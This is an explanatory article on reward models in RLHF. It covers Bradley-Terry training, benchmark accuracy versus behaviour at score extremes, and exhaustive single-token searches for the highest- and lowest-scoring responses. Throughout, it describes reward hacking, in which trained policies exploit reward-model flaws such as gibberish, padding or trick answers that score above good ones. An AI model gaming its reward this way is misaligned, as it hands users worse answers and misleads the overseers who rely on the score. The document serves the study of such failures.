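# What the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs of a reward model reveal

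## Reward models, their extremes and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. The reward model learns from a collection of these choices and can then score any text. A second network, the policy, produces responses, and training adjusts it until its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

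Researchers usually test a reward model on ordinary responses, which people wrote or language models generated when nobody was searching for extreme scores. But training pushes the policy away from these and towards whatever scores highest. Tests on ordinary text therefore don't establish how a reward model behaves at the top and bottom of its scale.

### From choices to scores

Much later work follows the recipe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI. They gathered 64,832 comparisons by showing paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asking which summary was better. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added one small layer, with random starting weights, that outputs a single number. The language model that supplies the starting weights is called the base model.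 Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design as still the most common, with the added layer reading the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response.

To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into a function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

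P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with y_c the response the labeler chose and y_r the one the labeler rejected, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

and the training procedure lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first answer is 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the labeler picks the first answer and 1.70 if the labeler picks the second. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training changes the gap between the two scores, has a magnitude of 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly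 by a wide margin therefore have little effect on it.

A probability suits the data better than a hard rule because people disagree. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of the comparisons they checked.

### What one score means

Adding 100 to both scores in the wool jumper example leaves the difference at 1.5, the probability at 82% and the loss unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. A score of 7 for a poem and 3 for an answer about tax does not mean the poem is the better response, because labelers never compared the two and the loss only compares scores within the same prompt.

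Even within one prompt, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, there is a basis for comparing learned scores only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Labelers compare readable answers with each other, not with a lone bracket or forty repetitions of a rare word, so the score of such a string depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable either. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored the same one-token answers to the same question with ten public reward models. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to about +17 for another, which does not make the first model harsher in any useful sense. The variance ranged from under 0.001 to almost 12. Researchers adjust for these differences by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their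 scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, while Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing them. The rescaled scores depend on which responses are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. The order in which a model ranks the responses to one prompt can be compared across models without rescaling.

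### How a policy uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so all the optimization comes from selecting the response, and it gets stronger as n increases.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is to maximize

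E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is a number that the developer sets. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It equals the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If the policy has become 100 times as likely as its starting model to write some response, that response contributes a log ratio of about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 it costs 0.46 units of reward.

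Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. A high enough score can still outweigh the penalty. The best policy under this objective is the starting model tilted towards high-reward responses, with β controlling the amount of tilt. Some developers drop the penalty.

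Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant shared by the rewards of all responses to that prompt.

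Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarely earned rewards a larger advantage, which matters for rare flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained with groups of eight responses and a reward of 1 or 0. By their formula, if six of the eight earn the reward, each gets an advantage of about 0.5. If only one earns it, its advantage is about 2.5, whether it solved the problem or used a trick. When all eight get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt doesn't steer training in any direction.

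The reward can also come from a process reward model or a judge. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole response, and a developer must then combine the step scores into one. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used the last step's score for one family of these models and the lowest step score for another. A judge is a language model that checks whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a reference answer, and its verdict serves as the reward. Developers use judges when no simple rule can check the answer.

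### Optimum and pessimum

For a given prompt, a reward model's optimum is the response it scores highest, and its pessimum is the response it scores lowest. Both depend on the set of responses being compared. Christian and colleagues, who wrote of "optimal and pessimal tokens", used the set of all single tokens. There are about 128,000 of these for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma, few enough for a computer to score them all. Reward models can have quite different optima even among single tokens.

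The number of possible responses grows quickly with length. With the Llama 3 vocabulary there are 16 billion strings of two tokens and about 3 × 10²⁵ strings of five, and nobody can score them all. Most of those strings are gibberish, so a researcher may prefer to look only at fluent text, which is a much smaller set with no sharp boundary. The set of responses that one policy produces is smaller still. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so in practice this set means the responses that turn up within a feasible number of samples.

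The highest score over a large set is never lower than the highest score over a smaller set inside it. If the best of all five-token strings scores 12, no fluent five-token answer can score above 12. Finding the maximum over the largest set would therefore show the worst that any policy could do. But a search that cannot visit every string may miss that maximum, so the highest score it finds is only a lower bound on it. Tiwari and colleagues describe their gradient search as establishing worst-case bounds, which is a little too strong for this reason.

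A reward model has a defect when its optimum is a bad response or its pessimum is a harmless one. A high score alone is not a defect, since the optimum over sensible answers to the wine question might be excellent advice.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers the expected true reward. A policy that raises its score by padding its answers with confident filler is hacking the reward under the broader definition, but under the stricter one only if the answers get worse.

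Both definitions require a true reward for comparison, and nobody has one for human preferences. Experimenters use a stand-in called the gold reward, which may be fresh human labels, a rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a larger reward model used in place of human judges. Wang and colleagues express the mismatch as a proxy gap, the true reward minus the learned one. A learned score is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so the size of the gap at a single response has no meaning. The important questions are whether the two rewards rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, and whether optimization moves the policy towards the response with the lower true reward.

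Stiennon and colleagues saw this early on. They trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target.

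Researchers disagree about how far reward hacking is inevitable. Wang and colleagues call it the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", because reducing many-dimensional human aims to a single reward loses information, and a strong optimizer will exploit that loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same framework but does not accept that conclusion, because a single number can correctly represent the ordering of responses for a particular task. The second position is logically sounder, since lost information does damage only if it would have changed the ranking and the policy can reach the responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. Both conditions can be tested experimentally for each combination of reward model and policy.

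### The average and the maximum

The standard test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks the same way as the human label. The summarization reward models did well on this test. The larger one agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs for news articles, which it had not been trained on, while labelers agreed with one another on 66.9%. Yet optimizing against an earlier reward model from the same project produced summaries whose scores ran counter to its labelers' preferences.

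Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose one ordinary response in 10,000 contains an odd string that the reward model scores above every good answer. A test on 1,000 pairs has about an 18% chance of including any such response, and one misranked pair lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Best-of-n with n at 10,000 would return a response with the odd string 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning draws even more samples. Each main run by Lyu and colleagues took 300 steps of 32 prompts with eight responses each, or 76,800 responses, so about eight flawed ones would appear even if the policy never changed. Training does change the policy, and every flawed response that gets a high advantage makes another more likely. *Optimizing the Score* observes that nothing in this process has to represent the evaluator's weakness, since keeping the high-scoring responses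 is enough.

A test on ordinary data averages over likely responses, while optimization pushes toward the maximum. Searching for the maximum directly could address this mismatch, but the worst flaw it finds may be a string that no policy would ever write. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about judges, noting that tests with fixed strings show which bad answers a judge accepts but not which of them a policy will find. The practical question is whether the extremes found by search predict the flaws that a trained policy exploits.

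Researchers search for a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring inputs in three main ways. Exhaustive token search scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a complete response to one prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds longer strings by using gradients of the score to propose token swaps, then keeping the swaps that most improve the score. In adversarial training, Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that score high on the reward model under attack and low on a second one.

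## What tests on ordinary responses measure

Developers normally judge a reward model by its preference accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known labels.

### Benchmarks and current scores

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt and two responses, one of which should score higher than the other. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and many are deliberately hard, such as those that pair a working program with a buggy version of it.

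Scores on RewardBench are now close to the maximum, but researchers still report them, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) did in November. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models, the best of which scored about 95%. They found that models scoring above 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80%. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on RewardBench, while an older 27-billion-parameter model from the same company scored 94.3. But on the other six benchmarks, the small model averaged 68.6 and the large one 67.4. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not all independent.

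*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. In five of the six domains, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For the factuality domain, the researchers made wrong answers by telling language models to include subtle errors. For precise instruction following, a program checks whether a response obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and leaves a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

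Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Some of that drop comes from having to choose among four responses instead of two. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would pick the right response out of four only about 86% of the time.

The top model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 over the six domains. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 85.0 for a system in which a language model consults rubrics and tools before it decides, and 86.0 when the system also gets evaluation material specific to each prompt. Some domains have fewer than 200 prompts, which puts the sampling error of an overall score at roughly one point, so 85.0 is not clearly better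 than 84.1.

A reward model can rank high on such a leaderboard and still give extreme scores to the wrong inputs. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored higher than good answers.

### Ten bad responses in a million

Suppose a policy has a million equally likely responses to a prompt. A reward model ranks all of them correctly except the ten worst, which it scores above everything else. The model puts two randomly drawn responses in the wrong order only if exactly one is among the ten. The probability of that is 2 × 10 × 999,990 / (1,000,000 × 999,999), or 0.002%, so the model's preference accuracy is 99.998%.

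A random sample of 100 responses has a 0.1% chance of containing one of the ten bad ones. A benchmark of 3,000 random pairs has a 94% chance of containing none, in which case the reward model would get a perfect score. But best-of-100,000 sampling returns one of the ten whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

A second hypothetical reward model makes the opposite mistake. It scores the ten best responses below all the others and ranks the rest correctly. It misranks exactly as many pairs as the first model, so its accuracy is also 99.998%. But best-of-100,000 with this model almost always returns one of the hundred best responses, because the other ninety are still ranked at the top. Accuracy counts misranked pairs regardless of where they occur in the ranking.

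### When a small error guarantees a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the test distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure the outcome as regret, which is how far the policy optimized for the learned reward falls short of the best possible policy. Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

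Their first result is that if the test distribution gives every input some probability, a small enough average test error guarantees that regret stays within any level a developer will tolerate. For a single prompt, the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward. That response can be worse than the truly best one by at most the sum of the learned reward's errors on the two. Since both responses have some test probability, those errors must show up in the average.

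However, the guarantee requires a very small average error. With a million equally likely responses, an error of 1 on a single response adds only a millionth to the average, so the average error must be below a ten-millionth of the reward range to guarantee a regret below 10%. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so some must have a test probability too small for any benchmark to measure.

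The second result starts from a fixed permitted error instead. However small that error is, under some realistic data distributions a reward model can stay within it and still produce a policy with high regret. This is possible when the responses of some bad policy have a total test probability below the permitted error. The reward model can then be correct on all other responses but score these high enough to make the bad policy optimal. The ten bad responses above satisfy this condition. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, with the ten at 0, and the reward model scores them just above 1, the average error is about 0.00001. A policy that fully optimizes the learned reward then has a regret of 1.

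Fluri and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, though it helps when the false scores are only slightly too high. In an example where β is 0.1, the ten bad responses together have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the starting policy. If their learned score were 1.01, they would stay very rare as long as good responses scoring near 1 were common. If it were 2.61, they would have about 99% of the optimal policy's probability even if every other response scored 1, and the average error would still be only about 0.000026.

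These are worst-case results about which reward models could exist. Experiments are needed to establish whether training on human comparisons tends to produce the harmful ones.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

The clearest early experiment is by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, and randomly flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much the gold reward improved, relative to the improvement from optimizing the gold reward directly. They used both best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update,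 and ran PPO without a KL penalty.

Accuracy on RewardBench partly predicted the outcome. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this weak, though researchers in many fields would call it moderate. Their stronger evidence is that policies trained against equally accurate reward models could turn out quite differently.

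They also varied which responses went into the accuracy test. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO, which optimized harder in these experiments, compared a very good response with a middling one. This fits the million-response example, since stronger optimization makes the top of the ranking matter more. Labeling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome from 0.64 to 0.67.

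Wen and colleagues then compared their results with a simple theory, in which the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the gold reward's share of the variance in learned scores. On average, a response with a learned score one point higher has a gold reward d points higher, and the expected accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, so half of any gain in the learned score would be real. In this theory the gold reward never falls, however hard a policy optimizes, but in the experiments it sometimes did. With one model as the gold reward, it barely fell under heavy optimization. With another, it clearly fell for nearly all the proxies, even though accuracy was similar. Unlike independent normal noise, a few bad responses with very high scores can explain such a fall.

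This experiment may make accuracy look more useful than it is, because all ten reward models started from the same base model. A flaw inherited from that base model could appear in both the gold reward and the proxy, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

Later studies have had mixed results. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 scores and the results on the seven tests was 0.87, which is good evidence that accuracy predicts the outcome of light optimization. But 16 samples are unlikely to include a response with a rare flaw. In the million-response example, best-of-16 would return a bad response about once in 6,000 attempts.

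Results differed under reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. When the reward model had the same starting model as the policy and was trained on the same kind of prompts used in PPO, benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The policy did much worse if either differed, even when the reward model's benchmark score was high. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training but "not sufficient".

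*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. A correlation among top models is hard to interpret, because their scores differ so little that other differences between them can have a larger effect on the results. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that pairwise accuracy on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, also correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting system.

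A reward model's score also depends on the choice of prompts. In results that Chen and colleagues compiled, the Skywork model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the reference rankings on IF-RewardBench, which tests instruction following. Instruction following was also the model's weakest area on RewardBench 2, but how weak it was can't be seen from the overall average.

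### Why a perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how these distances affect training. It focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's own responses to a prompt. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, training does little to shift the policy toward the better ones, even when the reward model ranks them all correctly.

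They proved that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the gold reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. This is because low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly during training.

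A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response far above all others, and a policy needs only one good response to improve. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but not to another's.

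The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small training steps. The second and third also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with real language models. Their gold reward was an existing high-quality reward model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured the following for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

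| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

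Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including two perfectly accurate ones with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

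High variance isn't enough either. In an experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. When training against a proxy continued long enough, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters more for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because the method depends only on how responses are ranked.

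The table also shows a problem with benchmarks that use other models' responses. The proxy with the highest accuracy on the dataset had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the model they were optimizing. Their reward models differed only in the amount of label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses together. Razin and colleagues varied where the training responses came from, so their experiment is the better test of whether the source matters.

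### What ordinary data reveals about preferences

A benchmark score shows how many errors a reward model makes, but not why it makes them. Several groups have used ordinary data to find out what these models score highly.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI looked for written rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices. One language model proposes rubrics, and a second uses each rubric to choose the better response in each pair. A rubric earns a high reward when those choices match the probabilities the reward model assigns to the same pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write better rubrics. The method searches over descriptions of the reward model, and the responses it compares are ordinary chatbot answers.

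The method produced rubrics for two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people resembling typical ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The typical-user rubric put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The expert rubric favored short, direct answers and penalized invented details. A third reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

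For the first group of users, rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. Roughly a quarter of the reward model's choices remain unexplained. A preference that matters only for strange strings would not affect this accuracy, so the method is unlikely to find it. The researchers don't know whether removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the result would produce a better policy.

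Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used statistics instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues in a public Anthropic preference dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, other things equal, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on that dataset. Some of these apparent errors may be bad labels, because GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on the dataset, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. Revel and colleagues also rewrote responses in a more positive tone, which made misranking more likely. Tiwari and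 colleagues tested process reward models with similar edits.

Another approach is to examine the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and interpret each one by reading the text that activates it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, also trained on Anthropic's dataset. The experimenters learned 32,000 features at each of six layers. To find the ones that affected the score, they took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps and estimated the effect of removing each feature. They then removed the most promising features to check the estimates.

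Some of these features were crude. One responded to "I don't know" by lowering the score. Removing it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others penalized web addresses and repeated text. Features for thanking the user and for admitting a mistake raised the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised its score. Removing the features eliminated only part of these effects.

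A reader of the post traced the penalty for web addresses to the training data. In 940 pairs a web address appeared only in the rejected response, and in 199 it appeared only in the preferred one. The penalty therefore reflects a real pattern in the labels, but the reward model applies it too widely. The same reader noted that the hand-written tests might show poor behavior on unusual inputs without showing that the model is crude on ordinary ones. Another reader asked whether the method works better than reading high-scoring examples and testing a guess, which developers already do. The experiment did not compare the two.

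### The case for ordinary data

Tests on ordinary responses weight each flaw by how often it occurs. If a reward model favors confident mistakes and such mistakes appear in 5% of responses, a sample of 1,000 responses will contain about 50 of them. They will also appear in the policy's first few batches of training.

Frequency is only useful, though, if the sample comes from the right source. The results of Razin and colleagues suggest sampling responses from the policy a developer is about to train, and sampling again as the policy changes. People can usually judge these responses because most are readable attempts to answer the prompt. They find it harder to compare how bad two meaningless strings are.

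Tests on ordinary data also need no search algorithm. When a gradient search finds no flaws, either the reward model is sound or the search was too weak, and it can be difficult to tell which. A random sample puts an upper bound on how often a flaw occurs. If 3,000 independent responses contain no example of a flaw, we can say with 95% confidence that the policy produces it in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 responses.

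A larger sample gives a tighter bound, and developers don't have to label all of it. In the million-response example, they could draw 100,000 responses, sort them by score and read only the top ten. They would find at least one of the bad responses 63% of the time, exactly as often as best-of-100,000 would return one.

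## Scoring every single-token response

Sampling ordinary responses is a slow way to find a reward model's maximum. If the set of possible responses is small, a computer can score them all and sort the results. Christian and colleagues did this for one-token responses with ten public reward models and called the method exhaustive token search. They loosely credit the idea to the programmer Bruce Dawson, who argued in 2014 that some mathematical functions accept only about four billion inputs, so a tester might as well try them all.

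### The procedure

The researchers chose their models from the RewardBench leaderboard of January 14, 2025. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the entire response to this prompt. A vocabulary includes English words, word fragments, words in other languages, pieces of program code, emoji, runs of spaces, and control tokens such as the end-of-text marker. Across four Gemma models and six Llama models, one prompt required about 1.8 million scores. Sorting each model's scores gives its optimum and pessimum, the highest- and lowest-scoring single tokens.

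| RewardBench rank | Developer | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Highest-scoring token | Skewness of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27 | LOVE | 0.44 |
| 3 | Skywork (v0.2) | Gemma 2 | 27 | LOVE | 0.07 |
| 5 | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 | LOVE | 0.88 |
| 10 | Skywork (v0.2) | Llama 3.1 | 8 | LIFE | 1.12 |
| 11 | nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8 | LOVE | 1.13 |
| 12 | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Love | 1.76 |
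| 17 | Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8 | LOVE | 0.50 |
| 19 | Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3 | freedom | 1.67 |
| 20 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 | LOVE | 1.06 |
| 31 | Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2 | LOVE | 1.46 |

Scoring every single-token response is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, but only for the prompt used. The search leaves out every one-word answer that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, and it includes a huge number of strings that nobody would give as an answer. The results don't seem to depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, though. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results across 54 variations of the wording.

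### The top of the list

Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some form of the word "love". Christian and colleagues look most closely at one of these eight and one of the other two. Both are by the developer Ray2333. One has 2 billion parameters and is built on Gemma 2, and the other has 3 billion and is built on Llama 3.2.

The Gemma 2B model gave its highest scores mostly to words for pleasant feelings, including "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy". The Llama 3B model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience". The researchers see a more emotional and interdependent picture of human value in Gemma's list, and a more individualistic and active one in Llama's.

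This contrast looks smaller in the scores than in the rankings. The Llama 3B model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, which by the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 53% of labelers would prefer "freedom". The same model gave lowercase "love" only 2.28, which predicts that 72% of labelers would prefer the word in capitals. Capitalizing "love" changed the score far more than replacing "LOVE" with "freedom" did, which the developer probably didn't intend.

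Other details in the rankings are also easy to overinterpret. The researchers note that the Gemma 2B model scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun fits the question. The scores were 3.875 and 3.859, which are a single step apart because the published scores in this range move in steps of 1/64. The same model ranked "sonder" eighth. The researchers identify it as the word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. That may be right, but "sonder" is also a common German prefix meaning "special", and a single score can't show which use the model learned from.

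The top of the list can also contain defects. For Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the second-highest token was the end-of-text marker, which amounts to an empty answer when it is the whole response. It scored above "life", "happiness" and about 128,000 other tokens. The top twenty also included "InterruptedException", the name of an error in the Java programming language. These two results are more worrying than a preference for freedom over love, because no reasonable person would choose either token as the greatest thing ever.

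### The bottom of the list

The two models that Christian and colleagues compare differ more in their lowest-scoring tokens than in their highest-scoring ones. The paper lists the 22 lowest for each model. The Gemma 2B model's list is mainly words for violence and sexual violence, slurs and profanities. It contains no code, but it includes "ransomware" and, for no obvious reason, "pathologist". In the Llama 3B model's list, 18 of the 22 tokens are pieces of code or rows of symbols, and the lowest of all is ".assertFalse", a command for testing software. Most of the other four refer to sexual violence or to gay people.

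Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness strongly influenced the Gemma model, while the Llama model shows stronger traces of training for helpfulness. But in their later 2026 paper, they report that the two models had the same developer and the same preference data, so a difference in what labelers rewarded can't explain the difference in the lists. The difference could instead come from the base model, the size of the network, or chance variation in training.

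Part of the contrast comes from the vocabularies. The Llama vocabulary has single tokens for many programming terms that the Gemma vocabulary splits up, so some of the code at the bottom of the Llama list could not have appeared on the Gemma list. When the researchers ranked only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, the contrast was smaller but did not disappear. Just eight of the Llama 3B model's 20 lowest tokens on that list are code or strings of symbols, and most of the rest are English words for violence, disease or groups of people. The Gemma 2B model's 20 lowest still include no code.

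The model page *GRM Gemma2 2B sftreg* lists RewardBench safety scores of 92.2 for the Gemma 2B model and 92.7 for the Llama 3B model. Two reward models can therefore get nearly the same score on a safety benchmark and still give their lowest scores to very different responses.

Whether this matters is less clear. The lowest-scoring response, ".assertFalse", counts as a defect because it is harmless. But it is also useless, and whether a useless answer scores below an offensive one makes little practical difference as long as both score far below the good ones. The low scores for words about gay people are more serious.

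### A long upper tail

In all ten models, the distribution of scores was positively skewed, meaning that most tokens got low scores and a few scored far above the average. The skew varied a lot between models, though, and one of the Skywork models had a nearly symmetric distribution.

The Gemma 2B model is typical of the stronger cases. Over the tokens shared by both vocabularies, its scores have a mean of −5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Its highest score, 4.59, is about seven standard deviations above the mean, while its lowest, −9.63, is only about three below. In a normal distribution, the highest of 256,000 scores would usually be about four and a half standard deviations above the mean.

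This upper tail consists mostly of good answers, so it isn't a flaw. Only a handful of tokens are sensible replies to the question, and a good reward model should score them well above the rest. Christian and colleagues add that the skew may suit RLHF, because training towards high reward depends most on distinctions among high-scoring responses.

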